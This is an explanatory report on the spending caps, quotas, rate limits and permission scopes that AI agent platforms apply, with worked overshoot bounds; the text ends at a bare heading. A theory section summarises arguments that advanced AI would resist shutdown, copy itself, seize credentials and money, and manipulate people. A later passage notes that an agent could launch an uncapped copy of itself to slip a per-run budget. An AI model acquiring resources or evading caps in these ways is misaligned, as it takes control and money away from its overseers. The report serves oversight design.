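# What deployed AI agent platforms can meter: quotas, spending limits and permission scopes

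## What a meter counts, and the resources an agent could gather

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (a text window for running commands on a computer), a web browser or an API (an interface through which one program uses another). The model itself only reads and writes text, and ordinary software around it, called the harness, runs the tools. The harness sends the model the task and a description of the tools. The model writes a tool call, such as a request to run a program's tests. The harness runs the tests, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or something stops it. Because the agent acts only through tool calls, the harness can refuse a call, hold it until a person approves it, or end the loop.

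Each turn of the loop uses tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes text. A token is roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one, and providers bill by the token. The harness resends the history at every step, so a long task uses far more tokens than the finished text contains. If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the harness doesn't trim the history, the tenth step reads about 20,000 tokens, the hundredth reads about 200,000, and all hundred together read about ten million. Tool calls use other resources, such as hours on a rented server, money on a payment card, or messages from somebody's account.

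### The parts of a limit

A limit has five parts: a quantity, a unit for it, a party that keeps the count, a moment when that party checks the count, and a consequence. A meter is the mechanism that keeps the running count. A cap is the count at which the consequence should follow.

Suppose a coding task has a cap of $5. The quantity is the cost of the model calls and the unit is the dollar. The harness calculates the cost from token counts and a price list, keeps a running total, checks it after every call and ends the loop once it reaches $5. If each call costs 40 cents, the total after twelve calls is $4.80, which is under the cap, so the harness makes a thirteenth. The total is then $5.20 and the agent stops. The extra 20 cents is the overshoot, the amount an agent uses beyond a cap before anything stops it.

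If a platform checks the total after every call, the overshoot is always smaller than the cost of one call. The overshoot grows when calls run in parallel, because ten helper agents may each have a call under way when their shared total passes the cap. It grows much more when the count is delayed. If an agent spends $30 an hour and the billing system updates every four hours, the account can go $120 past its cap before the meter shows it, whether the cap is $5 or $5,000.

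A harness can avoid overshoot by working out the most the next call could cost and refusing the call if the total might exceed the cap. In the example, the agent would stop at $4.80, with 20 cents unspent. This works only if the call has a known maximum cost. A purchase at a stated price has one, and so does a model call if the caller fixes the length of the reply. A shell command that starts a rented server doesn't, because the cost depends on when somebody switches the server off. That cost also wouldn't appear on the harness's meter, because the harness counts model calls and the cloud provider bills for the server.

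What happens when an agent reaches a limit can vary as much as what the meter counts. In an enforced budget, software outside the model applies a cumulative cap and stops or pauses the agent. In an advisory budget, the harness or the provider gives the model the figure and relies on the model to stay within it. A model that can see the figure can choose an approach that uses less of the budget or finish early, whereas an enforced budget that the model has no information about may cut it off halfway through editing a file. One system can use both. Some caps only send an email to the account owner while the spending continues.

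### Caps, rate limits and permission scopes

Three kinds of limit are easy to confuse because any of them can block an agent at a given moment. An agent that sends email can serve as an example.

A cumulative cap might allow an agent 200 messages for one campaign. The count only goes up, so message 201 fails whether the agent tries to send it on the first day or the ninetieth.

A rate limit caps use per unit of time, say 60 messages an hour. An agent that reaches it waits and then continues. At that rate, the agent could send 525,600 messages in a year, so a rate limit caps total use only if something else limits how long the agent runs.

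A permission scope defines which kinds of action a rule or credential allows, and on which objects. (A credential is a password, key or similar proof that opens an account or service.) The email agent's scope might allow it to send messages from the support address to existing customers but not to strangers. That scope would not limit how many messages it sends to customers.

Suppose an agent takes actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, and each action a uses an amount c(a) of a resource. A cumulative cap B requires that c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₙ) ≤ B. A rate limit puts a similar ceiling on the sum over each period of a fixed length. A scope is a set S of allowed actions, and it requires each aᵢ to belong to S but doesn't limit n. A platform can therefore check a scope by looking only at the current action, but to check a cap it needs a record of what all the earlier actions used.

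A rule is a cap only if the platform keeps a running count. A rule that allows "purchases of up to $50" is a permission scope, even though it includes a price, because the platform compares each purchase with $50 without adding the purchases up. An agent could make a hundred $50 purchases under this rule and spend $5,000.

A quota is a provider's cap on how much of a service one account may use or hold at once. A quota on holdings differs from a cumulative cap because the count can go down again. With a quota of eight servers, switching one off makes room for another, but eight servers running for thirty days still use 5,760 server-hours. Agents usually run under several kinds of limit at once, each with its own meter or none. A formal proposal called Agent Contracts would combine several resources into a single budget.

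### What theorists expect an agent to gather

Platforms meter what they bill for and use permission scopes to protect what they want to guard. A separate literature covers the resources a capable agent would find useful to gather for almost any task. Its lists, called resource lists from here on, are predictions about advanced systems based on arguments about rational behaviour. The earliest is older than any product that now runs agents.

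The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in February 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These include improving themselves, protecting themselves, acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute version he gave in March 2008, named the basic resources as "space, time, free energy and matter". Free energy is energy available to do work. He argued that systems would seek these resources because having more of them helps with almost any goal, and because a system has no built-in concern about whom it hurts in getting them.

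Omohundro predicted that a powerful enough chess robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, even though the goal of playing good chess includes nothing about resources. He also doubted that barriers would keep a system from modifying itself. He said it would treat an operating-system barrier as one more problem to solve, and might build "proxy agents" to do the computations that it could not do itself.

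A later text on Omohundro's website, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), adds trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get what others already hold. It also adds information, which systems would acquire by trading, spying, breaking in or using better sensors. Manipulation doesn't work on matter or free energy, so including it extends the list to the people who control resources.

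In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea more carefully as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* covers the same five.

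Bostrom lists time, space, matter and free energy under resource acquisition, much as Omohundro had. More computing would let a system run faster and for longer, or run additional simulated minds. More physical resources would let it build backup systems and perimeter defences. Bostrom discusses information under cognitive enhancement. The standard formal account defines the value of information as the difference between the expected result of the best decision made with it and that of the best decision made without it. This difference is never negative, but Bostrom notes that the account rests on idealisations that often fail, and that an agent with good expert advice may have little need of its own knowledge.

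One of his footnotes describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but if the agent loses nothing by using resources and has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. So an agent with a small task may still use a lot of resources.

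Bostrom also qualifies the thesis. Agents without the technology to acquire resources easily may often find that gathering more isn't worth the effort, and the same may hold for agents among rivals of similar power. His most dramatic cases concern a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition. An agent with a rented server and a company credit card is much more like the agents in his qualification.

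### A formal notion of a resource

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned these prose arguments into a mathematical model, which required them to define what a resource is. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

The model's universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At each time step t the agent holds a set of resources Rᵗ, which it may divide among the regions. If it sends resources R to region i, it can take any action in the set Aᵢ(R) there. Another function gives the resources that come back after the action, so an action can consume resources, produce them, or merely require them. Halting needs no resources, so the agent always has at least one move. It picks the feasible sequence of actions that leads to the final state it values most.

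In this model, a resource is anything whose possession makes more actions available to an agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares stress how general this definition is, giving energy and physical matter as concrete examples. Technology also counts, since an agent with the right machines and techniques can turn some resources into others. They represent space travel by letting the agent do nothing in a distant region until it has obtained and used up what it needs to get there. Computing power fits only crudely, for instance as a resource that lets an agent act more often than once every hundred turns. They expect a future model of agents with limited reasoning ability to better handle computing power, as well as information about logical truths that are hard to compute.

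Platform limits translate quite well into these terms. A permission scope removes actions from the list Aᵢ(R), whatever resources the agent holds. A quota on holdings limits the size of Rᵗ at every step. A cumulative cap is a stock of units that actions use up and that is never refilled, and a rate limit is a stock that refills over time.

The main theorem concerns a region whose state the agent does not care about. If the agent can harvest resources there without permanent loss, and those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could with no outside resources, then every optimal strategy includes harvesting in that region. A second version reaches the same conclusion for an agent that does care about the region, as long as it cares less about the region than about what the harvest would gain it elsewhere.

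A toy case called the Bit Universe shows the mechanism. Each region is a row of bits. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, which is enough to flip another bit from 0 to 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible but gives no weight to those in region h. If h has three bits and there are three 0s elsewhere, the agent can burn all three bits in h and flip all three 0s. As long as the other regions start with at least as many 0s as h has bits, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in h or all but one.

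In the model, an agent trades and cooperates only while that brings in more resources than taking them by force or other means. The proofs are simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares say, and apply to an agent that always finds the best strategy. They concede that the results may have little bearing on what a real program using heuristics would find.

### Power, and why some authors want it limited

Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* uses the word "power" where the earlier authors wrote about resources. He defines power roughly as whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives in a given environment, so money counts in a world with markets and a login counts in a world with computer networks. His examples of what a misaligned system might seek include financial resources, more computing, backup copies of itself, unauthorised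 capabilities, sources of information and channels of influence. They also include getting humans to do things for it and taking control of physical infrastructure such as factories.

One reason to limit such resources is that holding them makes harm easier, even when the agent has no plan to cause any. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, makes this point in its discussion of unwanted side effects. A designer might prefer that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if the robot never intends to use the water there. The paper suggests penalising the agent for getting into positions of influence. This would change what the agent learns to aim for, so it needs no external meter.

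The suggestion needs some measure of influence, and the authors considered one called empowerment. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's possible actions could carry about its future state. They saw that this measure is flawed because it reflects how finely an agent can control its surroundings and largely misses how much is at stake. For example, an agent that can only press or not press a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes has at most one bit of empowerment.

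Benson-Tilsen and Soares identify two broad options. Designers can avoid building powerful agents that maximise a goal without limit, which the paper classes as "limited optimization" or "domesticity", or they can choose goals that give the agent the right incentives in the places where people live. Like the influence penalty, both options concern how the agent is made.

### Nine categories

The lists merge into one checklist with nine categories of things that an agent on a computer could use or obtain.

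| Category | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and tokens | Processor time, model calls, rented machines | Bostrom; Carlsmith; in crude form Benson-Tilsen and Soares |
| Time | How long the agent runs | Omohundro; Bostrom |
| Money | Funds, credit, means of payment | Carlsmith |
| Energy and materials | Free energy, matter, physical space, machinery | Omohundro; Bostrom; Benson-Tilsen and Soares; Carlsmith (infrastructure) |
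| Standing access | Accounts, credentials and permissions that stay valid | Inferred from break-ins in Omohundro, prerequisites for entering a region in Benson-Tilsen and Soares, and unauthorised capabilities in Carlsmith |
| Information | Data, know-how, the results of hard computations | *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*; Bostrom; Carlsmith; as a possible extension Benson-Tilsen and Soares |
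| Copies and helper agents | Duplicates, backups, other agents that do part of the work | Omohundro; Bostrom; Carlsmith |
| Other people's resources | Anything the agent takes from, or uses at the expense of, someone else | Omohundro; *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*; Benson-Tilsen and Soares |
| Influence on people | Persuasion, manipulation, getting people to act | *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*; Carlsmith |

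The categories overlap. A stolen cloud password is both standing access and someone else's resource, and it also becomes computing once the agent uses it to start a server. Tokens are the platforms' own unit, and they stand in for computing because providers bill by them. Older texts discuss trade but don't list a currency, so money is a later addition. Standing access is the only category that no theorist lists under that name, but it is the closest to the formal definition, because a credential is useful only for the actions it allows.

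Technology has no row of its own because know-how belongs with information and machinery belongs with materials. Self-preservation and keeping one's goals intact have no row either, because they are aims, and there is nothing to count unless an agent pursues them by making backup copies.

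## Claude's token and dollar budgets for one task or session

Anthropic offers three ways to limit a single agent run, and which ones a developer can use depends mostly on who runs the harness. Developers who run their own harness can give Claude a task budget, a number of tokens to aim for. Developers who let Anthropic run the harness can set a session budget in dollars, and Anthropic's servers pause the agent when it reaches that amount. Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, runs its own harness on the user's computer and has options that end a run after a certain estimated cost or number of steps.

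### Task budgets

A harness calls Claude through the Messages API, Anthropic's interface for sending the model a conversation and getting a reply. A request can include a task budget, which covers the whole loop of calls that follows one user message. The API rejects budgets below 20,000 tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the feature launched in beta on 16 April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7. It was still in beta in November 2026, when Anthropic's developer guide *Task budgets* listed a dozen supported models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

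The budget covers the model's thinking (the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers), its tool calls, its visible text and the results that tools return. Each piece counts once, even though the harness resends the whole history with every request. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens checks some code for security problems:

1. Claude thinks and asks for a list of the code's dependencies, which takes 5,000 tokens and leaves about 95,000.
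2. The harness returns 2,800 tokens of output. Claude uses another 4,000 to think and request a text search, which leaves about 88,200.
3. The search returns 1,200 tokens and Claude writes a report of 6,000, which leaves about 81,000.

The agent has used 19,000 tokens of its budget. On a long task, the budget counts far fewer tokens than the model reads. In the previous section's hundred-step example, the model reads about ten million tokens, but a task budget would count only the 200,000 that are new. Reading ten million tokens costs $50 at Claude Opus 5's list price of $5 per million input tokens. It costs closer to $5 if nearly all of that text comes from the prompt cache, which stores text the model has already processed and lets later requests reuse it at a tenth of the price. The task budget would count 200,000 tokens in both cases, so a developer can't convert it into dollars without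 knowing how many steps the agent will take and how much of the text will come from the cache.

Anthropic's servers count the tokens and insert a marker with the remaining number into Claude's input, updating it as the work goes on. No software acts on this number. Anthropic expects Claude to use it to set priorities and to finish with a summary or progress report as the budget runs out. Claude may go over the budget when stopping partway through an action would cause more disruption than finishing it. The operator isn't notified when Claude reaches the cap and receives an ordinary final answer, which may be shorter than it would have been without one. Anthropic noted in a June 2026 version of the guide that API responses don't include the remaining amount, so operators who want it have to add up the tokens themselves.

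That version also warned that Claude may decline a task, cut its scope drastically or stop early with a partial result if the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding job that needs several hours. The current guide tells developers to run a sample of tasks without a budget first, then start with the amount that 99% of those tasks stayed under.

A separate setting, `max_tokens`, is enforced and cuts off a reply once Claude has generated the stated number of tokens. Anthropic recommends combining it with a task budget for a hard cap on cost, but `max_tokens` applies to each request separately and neither setting limits the number of requests. If a developer sets `max_tokens` to 128,000 and the loop makes 50 requests, Claude could generate up to 6.4 million tokens, which cost $128 at Opus 5.5's list price, excluding input charges. The combination is a hard cap only if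 the harness also limits the number of requests.

A new user message that carries no tool results starts a fresh budget, so an operator can let an agent that has run out continue by sending the single word "Continue". For now, earlier text still counts against the fresh budget while it remains in the conversation. The count also restarts when a harness replaces old messages with a summary, because Anthropic's servers then have no record of what the agent used before. To preserve the count, the developer has to send the remaining budget with each request. If Anthropic's own software does the summarising partway through a turn, the count carries over.

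### Session budgets in Managed Agents

Anthropic added session budgets to Claude Managed Agents on 7 August 2026. In this service, which has been in public beta since 8 April 2026, Anthropic runs the harness and also the sandbox (the isolated computer where the agent's commands run), unless the customer supplies their own sandbox.

A developer has to set the budget when creating the session, because the API doesn't accept one later. According to Anthropic's *Session budgets*, the amount must be a positive whole number of US cents. The developer can raise or lower the budget at any time, or remove it, but can't add another after removing it.

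The platform adds up what Anthropic calls the list cost, which has three parts:

- model tokens, at the public price of each model that the session uses
- web searches, at $10 per 1,000
- running time, at $0.08 per hour

A $5 budget would pay for 500 searches or 62.5 hours of running time if the agent used nothing else. Usage counts toward the cap at public prices, so customers with negotiated discounts may be billed less than the cap.

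Before each model request, the platform compares the session's cost so far at list prices with its cap. Once the cost reaches the cap, every thread (a line of work in the session, with a separate one for each helper agent) pauses before its next request. Requests already running still finish, so a session with a 50-cent cap may pause at 53 cents.

The developer then receives a usage report and a notice that the session has gone idle, with the stop reason `budget_reached`. The conversation and the files in the sandbox stay as they were. A paused session accepts the result of a tool call already under way or a person's answer to a pending approval request, but rejects new instructions. When the developer raises the cap above the amount already spent, the session resumes without any further message. Claude gets no warning or countdown, because Managed Agents doesn't support task budgets. At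 the cap, the platform stops sending it requests.

*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a tutorial published in Anthropic's Claude Cookbook on 23 July, gives an example of such a pause. The agent had to write a brief on the market for observability software, which companies use to monitor their computer systems, and its instructions didn't limit how many sources it could read. Avilla set the cap at ten cents. The session paused at 12 cents, after 13.7 seconds of running time and 11 tool calls, ten of them web searches, and the agent hadn't started writing. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent continued its research without losing its earlier work, wrote the brief and finished at $1.83, about 18 times the original cap.

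Avilla says the cap covers only token costs, which conflicts with the newer list of three charges above. The tutorial's numbers fit that list better. Ten searches cost ten cents at Anthropic's rate, while the 471 input and 606 output tokens that Avilla reports cost less than one cent at the list price of Claude Sonnet 5, the tutorial's default model. Those token counts may leave out text from the prompt cache, which could explain some of the gap, but that would take a lot of cached text for so short a run.

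All threads in a session share one budget, with no separate caps for individual threads. The platform prices each thread at the rate of the model it uses. Calls to an advisor, a second model that the agent can consult, also count toward the budget.

A deployment is a stored configuration that starts sessions, for instance on a schedule, and the platform copies its budget cap onto each session. If a deployment with a $20 cap starts a session every hour, the sessions together can spend $480 a day without any of them exceeding its cap.

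The platform also needs a price for everything it counts, so it won't create a budgeted session that includes a model without a public price. If such a model enters the session later, the session may pause, and the only way to resume it is to remove the budget permanently.

### Claude Code's dollar and turn flags

Claude Code's two limits are command-line flags that work only in print mode, in which Claude Code runs a prompt without a person at the keyboard, for example as part of a script. Developers can set the same limits through the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building Claude Code's loop into other programs. Both limits are off by default, according to Anthropic's SDK guide *How the agent loop works*.

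The `--max-turns` flag limits the number of turns. A turn is one pass through the loop in which Claude calls tools, so a final reply without tool calls doesn't count. In Anthropic's example, Claude runs a set of tests on the first turn, reads two files on the second, and on the third edits one of the files and runs the tests again. With a limit of two turns, Claude Code would have stopped before the edit. The count is exact, but a turn might contain a single short command or a dozen reads of large files.

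The `--max-budget-usd` flag caps a run's cost in dollars. Claude Code estimates the cost on the user's computer, from token counts and a price table that comes with the software, and stops the run when the estimate reaches the cap. Anthropic's *Cost tracking* warns that the estimate can differ from the bill, for example after a price change or when an old version of the software doesn't recognise a new model. On 7 October 2026 Anthropic halved the price of reading from the prompt cache with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a copy of Claude Code with the older table would still count those reads against the cap at the old price. Anthropic tells developers not to bill their customers from these estimates.

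When a run reaches its turn limit or dollar budget, the operator gets a result marked `error_max_turns` or `error_max_budget_usd`. The result has no final answer, but it includes the estimated cost, the number of turns and a session ID that the operator can use to resume the conversation.

Spending by subagents, Claude Code's name for helper agents, counts toward the dollar cap. From version 2.1.217, once spending reaches the cap, any attempt to start another subagent fails with the message "Budget limit reached", and Claude Code stops the subagents still running in the background. Anthropic doesn't mention subagents in its description of the turn limit. Claude Code doesn't support task budgets either, so Claude works there without Anthropic's token countdown.

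The dollar count covers one run. When an operator resumes a conversation, earlier spending doesn't count toward the cap. The `/clear` command, which empties the conversation, also resets the budget. A script that resumes the same conversation ten times with a $5 cap can spend $50, plus any overshoot.

### How far spending can pass a cap

A cap that the platform checks only between model calls still limits total spending if the cost of each call is limited. Let B be the cap, n the maximum number of calls in flight at once, and c the maximum cost of a single call. The platform starts a new call only while S, the total cost of finished calls, is below B.

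Consider the last call it starts. At that moment S < B, and at most n calls, including this one, are still running. Each adds no more than c when it finishes. No further call starts, so

total ≤ S + n × c < B + n × c.

With a cap of B = $5, n = 4 threads and a maximum cost of c = $0.80 per call, total spending stays below $5 + 4 × $0.80 = $8.20. It can reach $8.19 if the finished calls have cost $4.99 when all four threads start an 80-cent call at the same moment. With one thread, it would stay below $5.80. The possible overshoot depends on n and c but not on the cap, so $3.20 is 64% of a $5 cap and 3.2% of a $100 cap.

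The value of c can be much higher than 80 cents. Claude Opus 5.5 accepts up to a million tokens of context and writes up to 128,000 tokens per reply, at $4 per million for input and $20 per million for output. A call with 872,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output costs about $6.05 without caching. Four of those at once could take spending to just under $29.20 despite a $5 cap. Few calls are anywhere near this large, but a developer who wants a firm maximum has to limit the length of the conversation and the reply as well as the budget.

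The bound applies most directly to session budgets. Anthropic puts the maximum overshoot at one model request per thread, or n × c, where n is the number of threads. But the formula holds only if c also includes the cost of whatever the call triggers before the next check. In Avilla's run, the ten searches apparently came from a single script Claude had written, so their fees arrived together. Similarly, a command that runs for ten hours between two model requests adds 80 cents in running-time charges.

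It can also be hard to know n in advance. Since 9 October 2026 an agent in Managed Agents can write a workflow, a program that runs many other agents in phases. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention budgets, but if those agents draw on the session's budget, n depends on a program the agent wrote.

The bound is only approximate for `--max-budget-usd`. It applies to Claude Code's cost estimate, which may differ from the bill. It also requires a check before every call, including calls by subagents. Anthropic documents such checks for session budgets, but for Claude Code it says only that subagents' spending counts toward the cap and that, once the cap is reached, new subagents fail and background ones stop. If a subagent could make several calls between checks, c would have to cover all of them.

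The formula doesn't apply to task budgets, because no software blocks the next call when the tokens run out. A turn limit sets a different bound. With at most N turns and calls that cost at most c each, the main loop costs at most roughly N × c, so 30 turns at up to 80 cents each cost at most about $24. Subagents would add to this.

None of these limits avoids overshoot by working out the next call's maximum cost in advance.

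### User tests of the dollar flag

Individual users have published tests of `--max-budget-usd`. Each case below is one person's experience with one version of Claude Code, and the dollar figures are its own estimates, even where the testers call them bills.

In *Why --max-budget-usd Is Not a Hard Cap*, Ozmen asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a 5,000-word essay on the history of computing and set a cap of $0.05. Claude wrote the whole essay in one reply of 5,446 tokens over 126 seconds, and the task cost $0.152, about three times the cap. At Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million output tokens, the reply alone accounts for about $0.136. Claude Code could check the cost only after the reply was complete, when the agent had already overspent.

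LinuxJedi, a blogger who uses Claude Code at work, asked Claude Opus 4.7 for a 2,000-word essay on bees with a spending cap of $0.01. The run ended with an error after about four seconds and cost $0.084. Claude had generated only 48 tokens, which cost about a tenth of a cent. Nearly all the money went on roughly 31,800 input tokens, most of which must have been Claude Code's own instructions and tool descriptions, since the request was one sentence long. LinuxJedi notes that running the same command again is much cheaper, probably because of the cache.

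This flag therefore has a practical minimum, though Anthropic doesn't state one. Ozmen estimated that a call to Opus 4.6 costs at least $0.016 before Claude has done any work, and found that the cost was $0.017 with a cap of $0.01. Ozmen also reports that spending ended up near the budget with caps of $2 or more. This agrees with the bound, since the cost of one call is a smaller share of a larger cap.

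*Claude Code Exceeded USD Budget on Max?*, by the software vendor Aident, relays a report from a subscriber on a fixed-price plan, whose run with a $1 cap stopped for exceeding its budget while the displayed cost was still $0.00. Nobody had confirmed the cause, but Aident suggests that Claude Code stopped the run based on what the tokens would have cost at API prices. LinuxJedi also found that the budget flag works under both subscription and API billing. If Aident is right, a subscriber's run can hit a dollar limit without increasing the subscriber's bill.

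Anthropic's description of the flag has moved closer to what the testers found. When LinuxJedi ran the test, Anthropic described it as the maximum amount to spend on API calls before stopping, which a reader could easily take as a guarantee. By November 2026, Anthropic's *CLI reference* described the flag as stopping the run once estimated spending reaches the amount, and added that spending can exceed the cap and users should leave headroom.

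### What each limit leaves out

| Cost | Task budget | Session budget | `--max-budget-usd` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search fees | Not counted, although the search results use up tokens | Counted, at $10 per 1,000 searches | Apparently counted |
| Sandbox running time | Not counted | Counted, at $0.08 per hour | Not counted |
| Charges by outside services | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
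| Helper agents | Only the report that a helper returns | Counted, in one shared total | Counted |

The "apparently" is there because Anthropic doesn't say outright that the estimate includes search fees. It mentions them only when explaining that Claude Code applies a surcharge for processing data in the United States to tokens but not to "per-request fees such as web search". The entry for helper agents under task budgets follows from the counting rule. A helper that the developer's harness runs in a separate conversation makes its own requests, and only its report enters the main agent's conversation, as a tool result. The `--max-turns` flag has no column because it doesn't count tokens or dollars.

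Managed Agents customers can run the sandbox on their own machines, and the list cost doesn't include what they pay for those machines. A Claude Code user who runs the program on a rented server also pays for the server separately.

The largest gap is in the row for outside services. None of the three counts would include the rented server from the previous section, paid databases, text-message services or models from other companies.

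The cap can also miss spending by helper agents. A subagent that Claude Code starts in the ordinary way counts toward the cap. But an agent with shell access might also launch another copy of Claude Code from the command line, which would be a separate run with its own estimate, or with no cap if the agent left out the flag. Both copies could still charge the same Anthropic account, so an account-wide cap could catch spending that the first run's cap missed.

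## Spending caps on a company's model account

Model providers offer spending caps on the accounts they bill, and a cap covers every run charged to the account. A company can also keep its own count by sending its model requests through a gateway, a server between its programs and the providers.

Companies use gateways partly because a provider's bill may not show who spent the money. A program calls a provider with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill, and many companies give all their engineers the same key. When the internet services company Cloudflare (2026) announced spending limits for its AI Gateway on 5 June, it described finance departments that receive an invoice at the end of the month and can't tell which team or program was responsible for the charges.

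### How Cloudflare's gateway counts

An administrator can write up to 20 rules for a gateway. Each rule has an amount in dollars and a period, and it can apply to particular models, providers or labels. The labels are metadata that the calling program attaches to a request, such as the name of a user, team or agent. According to Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, a guide updated in August 2026, each request goes through these steps:

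1. The program sends the request to the gateway with its labels.
2. The gateway checks the running total under every rule that applies. If any total has reached its limit, the gateway returns error 429, the standard web code for "too many requests", and the provider never receives the request.
3. Otherwise the gateway forwards the request, and the provider sends back the model's reply.
4. The gateway works out the cost from the token counts and the model's price, and adds it to the totals.

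Suppose a request to Claude Opus 5.5 has 50,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. At list prices, the input costs 20 cents and the output costs 4 cents. The gateway adds these 24 cents to every spending total that covers the request, perhaps one for the model, one for the user and one for the whole company.

A rule can set a separate cap for each value of a label, such as each agent, or cap only one value, such as a single misbehaving agent. Separate caps multiply the amount at risk. If a rule allows $100 for each combination of agent and provider, ten agents using three providers can spend $3,000 in total.

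As with the limits in the previous section, requests already in progress can push spending past the cap, but here they may come from across the company. With 200 requests in progress at 24 cents each, the overshoot could reach $48. Cloudflare also describes the totals as "eventually consistent", so the gateway may briefly use an outdated figure, though Cloudflare doesn't say for how long.

By default, the gateway blocks requests at the cap until the period resets. An administrator can have it send them to a cheaper model instead. In Cloudflare's example, requests go to Kimi K2.6 once the budget for Claude Opus 4.7 runs out. An agent can then finish its task, but with a different model. Because the cheaper model also adds to spending, the company needs another rule for it to cap the total.

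These amounts are estimates, and Cloudflare refers customers to their providers for exact bills. When a customer uses its own provider key, the limits cover only models whose price Cloudflare knows.

### Fixed and rolling windows

Cloudflare offers daily, weekly and monthly limits, each with a fixed or a rolling window. A fixed window resets at midnight, on Monday or on the first of the month. A rolling window covers the most recent day, week or month, so each charge drops out of the total when it reaches that age.

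With a fixed monthly cap of $1,000, an agent could spend $1,000 on 30 November and another $1,000 on 1 December. A rolling 30-day window would block the second $1,000 until late December. If spending never overshoots the cap, a fixed window with cap B allows up to 2B in a period of the same length that spans a reset, while a rolling window allows only B.

Neither type of cap limits an agent's total lifetime spending. A $1,000 monthly cap allows $12,000 a year, so it is a rate limit measured in dollars. Anthropic's session budget, by contrast, never resets.

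### Caps from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI lets a customer set a monthly spending amount for the whole organisation or for a project, a division of the account with its own usage and limits. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, an alert only sends a notification. The amount becomes a cap only if the customer also turns on enforcement, after which OpenAI rejects requests once the spending it has recorded reaches that amount. OpenAI warns that enforcement isn't instantaneous and that spending can slightly exceed the cap, but it gives no figure for the delay.

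OpenAI has changed how it describes its project spending limits. *OpenAI*, a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison about the launch of projects in May 2024, quotes a settings screen on which OpenAI said it would reject requests above the monthly amount. A later forum thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes OpenAI as saying that requests would continue and the budget would only trigger alerts.

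A harness also has to check why a request failed, because waiting and retrying works for a rate limit but not for every error. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists separate error codes for a customer's own spending limit, the monthly usage limit that OpenAI assigns and an empty prepaid balance. Retrying doesn't fix any of these. An agent that responds to every 429 error by waiting briefly and retrying could keep doing so until the end of the month.

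Google lets customers set a monthly spending cap on its Gemini models for each project. It also sets a monthly cap for the whole billing account, and this cap rises with the customer's payment history. Google's *Billing* lists the account cap as $250 a month in the lowest paid tier, $2,000 in the next and $20,000 to $100,000 or more in the highest. When an account reaches its cap, Google pauses the Gemini API for all the account's projects until the first of the next month.

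Google is the only one of the three to specify the delay, which is about ten minutes for project caps. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says that users must pay for any overage during that time. Google also warns that batch jobs and agent sessions may run past a project's cap.

Many Gemini customers now pay in advance. When the balance reaches zero, Google stops every key on the billing account, although a delay can leave the balance slightly negative. A prepaid balance caps total spending because it doesn't refill each month. Automatic top-ups, which Google recommends to avoid interruptions, remove this cap. A separate monthly limit on top-ups caps spending again, but it resets every month.

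Anthropic customers can divide an account into workspaces and set a monthly spending limit for each, according to Anthropic's *Workspaces*. *Create and manage Workspaces in the Claude Console* lists email notifications as a separate option, which implies that the limit itself stops requests. Neither guide describes the error a blocked request returns or the delay before the limit takes effect. Limits for individual users exist only in the workspace that Anthropic creates for Claude Code.

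Companies that want such limits elsewhere can run Anthropic's own gateway, which *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes. Like Cloudflare's, it looks up a developer's spending before each request and adds the cost after the reply. If a model has no known price, the gateway counts usage at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens instead of treating it as free. If a developer cancels a reply, the gateway estimates the cost of the text already sent.

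By default, the gateway applies an organisation's cap to each person separately, so a $500 monthly cap lets 200 developers spend $100,000 between them. It also "fails open" by default, which means that if it can't reach its database within two seconds, it lets requests through and doesn't enforce the cap until the database returns. Administrators can choose to block requests instead, but then a database outage stops everyone's work.

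| Limit | What it covers | At the cap | How late the count may run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare gateway | Any mix of model, provider and label | Blocks requests or sends them to another model | Until a request finishes, plus a short unstated delay |
| OpenAI hard limit | Organisation or project | Rejects requests | Short, with no figure |
| OpenAI alert | Organisation or project | Sends a notification only | No figure |
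| Google project cap | Project | Stops requests | About ten minutes, or longer for batch jobs and agent sessions |
| Google account cap | All projects on a billing account | Pauses the Gemini API | No separate figure |
| Anthropic workspace limit | Workspace | Apparently stops requests | No figure |
| Anthropic gateway | Each developer | Rejects requests | Until a request finishes |

### Why a rate limit doesn't bound spending

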